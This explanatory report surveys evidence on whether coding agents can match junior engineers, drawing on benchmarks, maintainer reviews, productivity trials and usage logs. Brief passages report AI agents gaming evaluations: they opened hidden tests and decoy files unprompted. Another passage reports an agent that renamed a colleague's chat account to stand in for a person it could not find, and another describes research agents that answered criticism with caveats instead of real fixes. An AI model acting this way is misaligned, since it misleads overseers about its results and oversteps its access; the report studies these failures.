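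Agents also looked for the answers without being told to, opening the hidden tests in 234 runs of the main experiment. Destefanis and Aste repeated the key conditions with decoy files in place of the tests, and an agent opened a decoy in 80% of those 244 runs. The success rates from the main experiment may therefore be too high, but the findings on shared files and on coordinators held up in the repeat.

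### An agent among simulated colleagues

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), an older benchmark, places a single agent in a simulated small software company with its own code repository, file store and chat program. Its 175 tasks cover software development, project management, finance and other office work. In some tasks, the agent has to get information over chat from colleagues played by a language model.

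The best agent at launch ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and completed 24% of the tasks. The researchers later reported 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are older than GPT-5, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

One agent in TheAgentCompany asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next. The colleague suggested Chen Xinyi on the frontend team, but the agent treated the task as finished and never contacted her. Another agent couldn't find the person it needed in the chat, so it changed a different user's name to that person's. The first failure resembles those in CooperBench, where agents received each other's plans but didn't adjust their own work. TheAgentCompany has no version of its tasks in which the agent already has the colleagues' information, so its results don't separate the shortfall caused by dealing with colleagues from the shortfall caused by the work itself.

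### Would a person be an easier partner?

Working with people may require different abilities from working with other agents, though Khatua and colleagues assume the abilities are the same. Two copies of a model share the same blind spots, whereas a human partner in the Jinja task might have read "on by default" and objected. People also notice when their questions go unanswered and ask again, so a competent colleague could rescue many of the failed runs.

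Working with people is difficult in other ways, though. They leave work half finished over a weekend, expect others to remember what they said last month, and reply hours later, whereas agents in CooperBench got each other's messages at their next step. The benchmark probably exaggerates some problems and leaves out others, so the 42% loss between two copies of GPT-5 shouldn't be used to predict how GPT-5 would do with a human colleague.

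Some evidence suggests that stronger models are better partners in general. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) tested agents on three cooperative games, including Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The most capable agents set new records for playing with unfamiliar partners in two of the games, and weaker models did worse. However, games have fixed rules and an agreed goal, so players don't have to clarify what a task requires.

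### Whether agents need teammates at all

The more practical objection is that if one agent does better than two, a company can avoid the problem by giving both features to one agent. GPT-5.5 working alone took only 24 seconds longer than two agents working as equals, so splitting the work saved almost no time.

The best models seem to gain little from working in teams. *TeamBench* (2026) divides each task among agents with separate roles and prevents them from doing each other's jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20 points higher in a team than alone, but Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model tested, gained only 2.2 points, and some models scored lower in a team. Extra agents can help one that would otherwise get stuck, but they also add chances for error.

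When a job does need several agents, they can take turns. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) compared arrangements for GPT-5.5 on 14 pairs of closely linked features. Agents working at the same time passed 2 pairs, while a single agent and two agents taking turns each passed 5. When the first agent left a test that the second had to keep passing, they passed 8. The extra test didn't help on a second set of 14 pairs, and all the samples are tiny. But across 28 pairs, taking turns never broke a feature that a single agent had got right, while working at the same time did so in one pair out of four.

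A company could also plan the work to avoid collisions. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem, dividing the work in advance so that agents running at the same time change different parts of the code, and merging each change before the work that depends on it. The paper notes that this works only if the assignments are accurate and the agents stay within them. CooperAgents found accurate assignments hard to get. When a planner split closely linked features by region of the code, 12 of 14 merges conflicted, because nobody knows exactly which lines a feature will change until it is written.

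The objection is a good one for a codebase that only agents edit. CooperBench scores are then weak evidence of what agents can deliver, because the company can remove most of the need for coordination instead of waiting for models to get better at it. Some of the work junior engineers do would no longer be needed, even though no agent had learned to do it.

A team of people and agents can't queue its work without making people wait for agents, or agents for people. A colleague rewriting a refund query, for example, isn't on the agents' schedule and may not know on Monday which lines they will change by Thursday. Ko and colleagues found at Microsoft that much of the reasoning behind code is known only to coworkers, so even an agent with the codebase to itself for a day would have to ask the people who wrote it about that reasoning.

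*SWE-Touch* tests a small part of working with teammates by having a user edit the code while the agent is working on it. Agents' scores fell by up to 16.5 points because of the edit, not the message that came with it. Agents also did worse on the longer tasks of SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE when the user changed the code. To handle such edits, an agent would have to notice that the files had changed, reconcile the new code with its plan, and retest whatever the edit had affected.

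## Grading by the people who would have to accept the work

Most of the experiments so far changed the task and graded the results with automatic tests. Another approach keeps the task and the agent's patch, and asks the people responsible for the code whether they would accept it. On the refund ticket, an agent might correct the query but also add a column for each refund's type. The patch would pass a hidden test that checks only for the April row, but the reviewer would send it back because the extra column would break the import.

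### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four active maintainers review 296 pull requests that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. The pull requests covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

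The maintainers reviewed the patches in private copies of their projects on GitHub and either accepted each one or requested changes, as they would in real life. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch. It asked them to ignore missing tests because it hadn't prompted the agents to write proper ones, which made the review a little easier to pass than usual. The maintainers also had to review without the projects' automatic checks, which don't run on such old versions of the code.

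Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, and used the other 31 to check this. Those 31 covered 27 issues, and a valid fix had failed the tests on only one of them.

### Adjusting for strict reviewers

Reviewers disagree with each other, and a project's standards change over the years. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them the second time. On average they rated these changes about 90% of the way to mergeable, so most of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches.

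Maintainers accepted only 68% of good human changes, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by that figure. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. Test scores need no adjustment because all of the human changes pass the tests.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test score, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. The two gaps imply that the average model scored about 58% on the tests and had an adjusted acceptance rate of about 34%.

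The adjustment is imprecise. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the model in the example between 42% and 62%. METR's published error ranges don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied a lot between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so subtracting 24 points from a benchmark score can't be relied on to give the right figure for another codebase. But all three projects showed a gap, and it hardly changed when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

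### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder stresses that many rejections were for functional errors, not style. Even a company that might accept untidy code when in a hurry couldn't accept a patch that leaves the bug unfixed.

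The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also differed between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many that would previously have failed the tests now failed on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

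METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Horizon if tests decide | Horizon if maintainers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

Sonnet 4.5 comes first in both columns, but GPT-5 drops from second to joint last. These estimates are rough, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate beyond them. But the gap between the columns is too large for this imprecision to explain. Sonnet 4.5's horizon is about six times as long when its work is graded by tests as when it is graded by maintainers.

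### A weak result about the trend

Forecasters need to know whether acceptance is rising as fast as test scores. In METR's data, after adjustment, acceptance rose by roughly 18 points a year and test scores by roughly 28. The difference of 9.6 points a year has a standard error of 5.5 points, so it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The difference also depends on which models are included. When METR counted only models that had led the field at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. That result is compatible with acceptance rising faster than test scores or much more slowly. On scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster, by 12 points a year. METR calls its evidence on the trend weak, and five models are probably too few to settle the question.

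### One attempt and no comments

The agents had one attempt and received no comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, so METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of passing review. It expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems with quality and conventions. OpenAI used such a prompt on FrontierCode, instructing GPT-6 Astra to follow the repository's conventions.

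This is a fair reply. A junior engineer's first pull request often comes back with comments too, and their manager cares more about whether the second version is right. METR's figures are acceptance rates for first drafts. A better experiment, which METR suggests, would measure how long agents and people each take to finish a patch that maintainers accept. Acceptance rates for agents' pull requests on GitHub reflect some revision after review, but people choose which tasks to give those agents.

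Models have also improved since Sonnet 4.5, so what holds agents back in review is changing. On FrontierCode 2.0, which also grades work on whether it could be merged, Claude Fable 5.2 scored far above its predecessor.

In an earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The human versions of these tasks averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with 17 in the later study. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff, who knew the work was an agent's, reviewed 15 of the attempts and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

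Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had incomplete documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one had a mistake in its core function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person could finish one of these four in 26 minutes on average, while the maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per task to do the work from scratch. A patch that nobody would merge may still save more than half of the work, if reading it doesn't take too long. Both projects have unusually high standards, and the time estimates are guesses by people who don't maintain the code.

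### Tests that reject good work

Automatic tests can also be too harsh. OpenAI explained in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* that many tests in the original benchmark were overly specific, and some had nothing to do with the issue, so they could fail a correct solution. The Verified subset was meant to solve this. But in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026), OpenAI reported that at least 59.4% of the tasks in a new audit had tests that rejected working solutions.

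OpenAI audited only the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed, which would tend to have more faulty tests than the rest. Its figures come to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, which is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had estimated.

If so many tests reject good work, METR's acceptance rates are too low, because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. The error is probably too small to remove the gap. Even if agents had correctly fixed all the tasks in that 16%, and maintainers had accepted those patches as often as the others, the adjusted acceptance rate would rise by about 10 points and the gap would still be around 14. METR's own check found far fewer wrongly rejected patches, although it was small and METR didn't choose the patches at random. The two groups were also looking for different things, since a maintainer may refuse a patch that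 works correctly.

OpenAI had advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, investigator agents and a researcher identified 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

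Some tests require details that the description never mentions, so correct solutions fail. Others check too little, so incomplete fixes pass, and the engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. OpenAI attributes these faults to how the tasks originated. Contributors and maintainers wrote the original issues and code during long conversations, and they wrote the tests to check one particular change. They agreed on much of what the tests require in discussion but never added it to the issue.

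The top score on SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%, which looks odd given this audit. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that score must come from broken tasks. The model either benefited from tests that check too little or produced details that nobody had asked for, perhaps because it had seen the project's later code in training. OpenAI competes with Anthropic, whose model got that score, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic. A test score can therefore understate how often an agent fixes the bug while overstating how often a maintainer would want the fix, and more careful tests would remove only part of the difference.

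### Would a client pay for it?

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) applied the acceptance standard to whole jobs in *Remote Labor Index*. They collected 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already completed them. Each comes with the written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and the whole set cost over $140,000.

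Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. They agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Two of the researchers rechecked 50 random projects and found no case where the evaluators had wrongly rejected good work.

The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to this standard in October 2025. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Better models account for only part of this rise, because the newer agents also had up to 24 hours per project, professional design software, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out.

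These figures are much lower than coding scores, but they are weak evidence about software engineers because the largest categories include video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio and architecture. There are some games and web applications, but Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end and desktop development because evaluators couldn't easily inspect the results in a web browser. A coding agent that fails to animate an advertisement may still be good at fixing a refund export.

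The index also leaves out most of what makes the refund ticket hard. The freelancers supplied complete briefs, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that needs a team or contact with the client. They also instructed agents not to ask questions. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that because the tasks are so well-defined and self-contained, even high scores would not mean that agents could automate a whole profession. The low scores are informative for the same reason, since agents failed most of these projects even with complete briefs.

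The human evaluators are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens the files and inspects them as a client might. The center tuned the judge until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, then used it to grade newer ones.

| Models | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, used for tuning | 3.3% | about 3% |
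| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but accepted two to three times as much of the newer models' work as it should have. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Catching this required opening the 3D model in design software, which agents are bad at. Language models can inspect code more easily than a 3D design, but experiments such as SWE-Together, where a model grades the final work, could still have a similar problem. A judge that was accurate on last year's agents may accept too much of the work of this year's, which would make progress look faster than it is.

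Agents in the index were also no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer, and perhaps slightly more likely, which complicates the use of time horizons. For example, an agent may be unable to transcribe a short piece of music that a professional could transcribe quickly, yet take only minutes to make digital artwork that takes a person hours. The Center for AI Safety accepts that longer tasks are harder for agents within some fields, including coding, but found that this doesn't hold across remote work in general.

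### When agents do get feedback

METR's agents might have done better with a reviewer's comments. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents plenty of comments on a much harder kind of work. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would, from 1 to 6.

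They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections, but the engineering wasn't the reason. The agents repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts, and the only fault they couldn't get past was a bug in their own scaffold. Before the results came in, nine of the 11 project collaborators who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

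The agents lacked judgement about which experiments would answer the question. They tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, got poor results, and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. One agent tried a few ways of detecting when a model's data has changed, then argued that no method of that type could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that inference "a huge leap".

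Another agent reviewed the drafts throughout the work and accepted none of them in 15 rounds of revision. Many of its criticisms matched those the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redoing the weak experiments, as they needed to. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers were longer than the conference allows, even though the instructions had set a length limit.

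On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, a critic improved the agents' work. One likely reason is that a client's brief describes the finished product, so a criticism usually identifies something specific to fix. But when a reviewer says that an experiment doesn't support its conclusion, the agent has to work out what evidence would. Code review includes both kinds of comment. An agent can easily act on "don't add a column", but "this is the wrong place to fix it" may mean starting again.

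Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They reran one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and saw most of the same failures, although that agent did find realistic data. A manager wouldn't expect a new graduate to produce publishable research in a week, but would expect one to keep to a page limit and to realize by the fifteenth rejection that adding another caveat wouldn't help.

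## Trials and usage records from real software work

Most of the coding tasks in the experiments so far came from work that somebody had already finished. Researchers can also study agents on work that still needs doing. Some have run randomised trials comparing how long developers take with and without AI. Others have analysed logged conversations with agents and the pull requests that agents submit on GitHub.

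### Sixteen developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which is now mainly of historical interest because the AI tools are so old. Its 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had very high standards for contributions.

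The developers listed 246 real issues they wanted to work on, which took two hours each on average. They predicted how long each issue would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor, though they could choose not to use AI. They reported how long they spent on each issue, including time spent on any changes the reviewer asked for.

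The researchers measured the effect as a percentage change in time:

Change = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI − 1

Using AI increased the time developers took to complete an issue by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. An issue that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken about 119 minutes with it. The developers had expected it to take 76 minutes, and after the study they still believed that AI had cut the time to 80. Economics experts predicted 61 minutes and machine learning experts predicted 62.

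Developers' impressions of how much time AI saves them are therefore poor evidence, at least for tools they are still getting used to. Only 44% of these developers had used Cursor before.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warn that several of these are specific to this setting, so the result doesn't show that AI slowed down other developers at the time. They also cite an earlier experiment in which developers using AI were 56% faster at writing a very basic web server, with the tests it had to pass visible to them. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but their results are what we would expect if help with well-specified tasks carries over poorly to issues in a mature codebase.

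### The developers who stayed away

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe the results, and why they don't trust them, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
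| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the developers had predicted a substantial time saving, so their predictions seem to have been somewhat informative.

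The true speedup was probably larger than the measured one, because the study missed people and tasks that would have shown it. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without, which kept time savings of 90% out of the data.

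Other problems affected the measurements themselves. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while working on something else, and couldn't say how long either had taken.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concludes that recent models materially speed developers up. METR bases this partly on conversations with participants, because the estimates alone are too uncertain to establish it.

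METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) reports a more recent pilot in which no one had to work without AI. Researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

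The newer model was more useful to people, as its benchmark scores suggested, which is some evidence that benchmark rankings carry over to usefulness. But the participants knew exactly what they had to improve and could measure it with a clock, so the pilot tests whether benchmark skill helps people with another well-specified task.

### What a time saving says about the agent

These trials measure how useful an agent is to a person, so they test transfer only indirectly. Suppose a new hire spends three hours on the refund ticket: one finding out which refunds the finance department wants, one writing the fix, and one getting it through review. An agent that wrote the fix instantly would save a third of that time without noticing any gaps in the request.

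A slowdown wouldn't prove that the agent lacked the wider skills. An agent might do a whole ticket correctly and still slow its user down if the user read every line and checked every claim before trusting the work.

In METR's first two trials, the developers supplied much of the knowledge that a junior engineer would have to acquire. They chose the issues themselves, and those in the first trial knew the code extremely well. They could tell the agent the project's preferred design or reject a bad approach at once. Somebody new to the codebase couldn't do this, but might gain more from the agent's help. Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies of generative AI tended to find bigger benefits for less experienced workers.

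### More code and slower reviews

Company records can show whether faster coding leads to more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms, covering January 2021 to March 2026. They compared firms that had adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all.

After adopting coding agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. The number of issues they resolved didn't rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. A resolved issue usually means that the finished code has gone live. Reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments.

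Chen and Stratton conclude that code review became the bottleneck. More code for the same number of reviewers would slow review even if all of it were good, but a larger share also needed revision, which suggests that first drafts got worse. This fits METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass a benchmark's tests. The firms weren't chosen at random to adopt agents, so the comparison is valid only if early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar trends.

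Results may differ at the companies that build the models. According to Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents must have at least doubled researchers' total output there, assuming that a line of code is still as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling. Chen and Stratton's results give reason to doubt Kwa's assumption about lines of code at ordinary firms, though their data end just before the quarter Kwa examined.

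### What real users ask for

Logged sessions show more directly what agents do when requests are incomplete. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed a tool that records their conversations with coding agents and tracks which lines of the final code the agent wrote.

People use coding agents for more than writing patches. The most common specific request was to explain existing code, at 18% of messages, compared with 12% for writing new code. In a quarter of sessions, users wrote all of the final saved code themselves and used the agent for other things.

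Their first instructions are also much less complete than a benchmark's. Raghavendra and colleagues call most of them brief, incomplete or vague, though this is a general description, not a measurement. Baumann and colleagues label whole sessions by the user's style, such as "vague requester" or "expert nitpicker", but have no label for how much a first message leaves out. A short message can also be complete. An agent that can run the tests may need nothing more than "Fix the failing test".

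Users corrected the agent after about 46% of their messages and interrupted it while it worked after another 4.5%. In one session, a user asked for a change to a README file, the introductory document in a repository, and the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. In another, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting after the user corrected it.

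Not all of these corrections were the agent's fault, because Baumann and colleagues also count changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests". A small language model classified the messages, and it agreed with human labels on whether a message was a correction only 79% of the time, so the true rate could be well above or below 46%. There is also no human rate to compare it with. Some correction is a normal part of working together, but nobody has counted how often a senior engineer corrects a junior in a similar conversation.

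Users saved only 59% of the code that agents produced. They deleted most of the rest, and agents rewrote some of it. In the dataset's earlier release, from April 2026, the figure was 44%. The increase may come from better agents, but the newer release also covers many more projects and a different mix of agents.

Most sessions still went reasonably well, with a language model rating 87.5% of them at 50 or more out of 100 for success. But the recording tool links sessions to saved code, so it can miss those in which the user gave up and kept nothing. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if such sessions made up 30% of the total and each scored zero, the average rating would drop from 73 to 51.

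### Asking and being interrupted

In SWE-chat, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), however, finds that across 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, Claude stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A blog post by Cosmic, a software company, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%.

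The difference surprised Baumann and colleagues. One possible reason for it is that they seem to count uses of a special tool for asking questions, while Anthropic had Claude read the sessions and classify why each turn ended. If Claude ended a turn by writing "Do you want chargebacks included?" as ordinary text, only Anthropic's method would count it. The users also differ, since SWE-chat covers open-source developers who agreed to publish their sessions, while Anthropic's study covers Claude Code users in general.

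Even Anthropic's higher figure includes few questions about unclear requests. Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request 13% of the time, and to ask for a missing password or other access 12% of the time. If the 13% share also holds for the most complex tasks, Claude asked about an unclear request in roughly 2% of turns on those tasks.

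People interrupted Claude most often to supply missing technical context or correct something (32% of interruptions). On the most complex tasks, that is again about 2% of turns, under the same assumption. If so, Claude asked about unclear requests about as often as people interrupted for this reason.

In SWE-chat, users were ten times as likely to object after the agent had finished as to interrupt it. Comparing Claude's questions only with interruptions therefore makes it seem better at knowing when it needs help than comparing them with all corrections would. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

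The number of interruptions is also hard to interpret because it can rise when people trust an agent with more. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users were twice as likely to let it act without approving each step. They had probably stopped checking everything in advance and stepped in when they saw a problem.

### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

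The outcome is easier to see on GitHub because a maintainer either merges a pull request or doesn't. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports how often maintainers merged pull requests for different types of change.

| Type of change | Pull requests merged |
|---|---|
| Chores, such as routine upkeep | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Performance improvements | 55.4% |

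Agents did best on routine work, where a request usually leaves less to interpret, but maintainers may also review documentation less strictly, according to the paper. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) also found higher acceptance for maintenance than for features and bug fixes. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 46% of fixes by four agents were rejected.

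The exact acceptance rates depend on how researchers select and count the pull requests. For the coding agent GitHub Copilot, the first of these studies reports a rate of 68% and the second reports 45%.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study in which maintainers merged pull requests written with Claude Code less often than ones the same developers wrote themselves for the same projects. Weaker contributors or stricter projects therefore can't explain the gap, but the developers may have given Claude different tasks from those they did themselves.

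Some pull requests are rejected for reasons other than the agent's failure, however. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by hand. It found that 36% had a visible failure by the agent, 31% had a cause elsewhere in the project's workflow, and 33% had no stated reason. The shares differed widely between agents, with visible failures accounting for 48% of rejections for OpenAI's Codex but 24% for Devin.

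Pull requests from AI agents are rejected for incorrect or incomplete code and failed tests, but also for reasons that have little to do with programming. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which sorted 600 rejected pull requests, lists features nobody wanted, duplicates of other submissions and changes sent to the wrong branch. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), logistical and procedural reasons were the second most common among 92 rejections.

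A correct refund fix could become a duplicate if a colleague merged their rewrite of the same query first. Whether that counts as the agent's failure depends on whose job it was to check for other changes. A manager would expect a junior engineer to find out whether anyone else was already changing the query. The person who gave the agent the task may not have expected that of it, or may have known about the rewrite and forgotten to mention it.

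### Chosen tasks and guided work

People tend to give an agent work they think it can do, and this affects every acceptance rate. Suppose an agent gets 82% of its documentation changes and 66% of its features merged. If four fifths of its work is documentation and the rest is features, its overall rate is 79%, but with the proportions reversed, the same agent's rate is 69%.

The same problem makes trends hard to interpret. In SWE-chat, the rates of questions, interruptions and corrections stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, although better models came out during that time. Users may have moved on to harder tasks, which could hide any improvement in how easy agents are to work with. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, estimates that the value of the average session's work rose by 27% between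 October 2025 and April 2026.

Researchers can't settle this by rerunning old sessions with a new model because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the user's recorded replies may no longer fit what the new model does.

Success may also depend heavily on the person guiding the work. In the same Anthropic study, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Evidence such as passing tests confirmed success in 15% of Claude Code sessions with users who seemed to be novices at the task, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions with users who seemed to have intermediate or greater expertise. The comparison accounts for differences in the type and value of the work, but a language model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts.

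Expertise here means knowing the subject, not necessarily how to program. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can say exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices when it gets an unusual case wrong at the end of the month. If the accountant on the refund ticket worked with Claude directly, they could rule out chargebacks in the first message, and the session might succeed without Claude having to discover anything. On GitHub, the resulting pull request would look the same as one from an agent that had noticed the ambiguity itself.

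Logs are also limited as evidence of whether Claude asks for the context it needs. Unlike HiL-Bench tasks, real requests don't come with a list of what is missing. A researcher can therefore count the questions Claude asked and see whether the user answered them, but can't count the questions it should have asked, unless the user later complains.

### Jobs for young workers

Payroll records are even less direct evidence of what agents can do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen behind that of their peers. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on engineering employment at the firms they studied, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 13.8%. Even if firms are hiring fewer junior engineers because of agents, that wouldn't show that agents have a junior's wider skills.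 Managers at Microsoft used to start new developers on small, clearly described tasks. A senior engineer with an agent may now finish those so quickly that few are left for beginners, but still have to do the wider work personally, such as asking finance what it means by a refund. Firms may also hold off hiring because they expect better agents next year, or for reasons unrelated to AI.

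## Staff surveys and case reports that compare models with junior employees

Anthropic has asked its staff whether a model could replace a junior colleague. The question comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety precautions to what its models can do. One threshold in the policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company linked this threshold to AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4), a stricter tier of precautions than it was using for its models.

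These researchers train and test AI models rather than fix refund exports, but they write a lot of code and, like any junior engineer, have to work out what their colleagues need. "Fully automate" is a high bar, because a model that did nine tenths of the job and left the rest to a person wouldn't meet it.

### Why benchmarks stopped helping

At first, Anthropic could rely largely on benchmarks. In 2025, it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified and on internal tasks such as forecasting a time series, training a language model and writing a compiler. It also surveyed its staff.

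Benchmarks can show that a model is unable to do a junior researcher's job, but they can't show that it is able to. A model that fails at small, well-specified research tasks can't do the job, while one that passes every test may still be unable to plan a month's work or notice that a request makes no sense.

By November 2025, the scores were too high to rule anything out. Models were close to the maximum score on all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability, according to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card (Anthropic's published report on the model), which Hjalmar Wijk cited in a post that wunan shared on LessWrong. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

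### Sixteen employees

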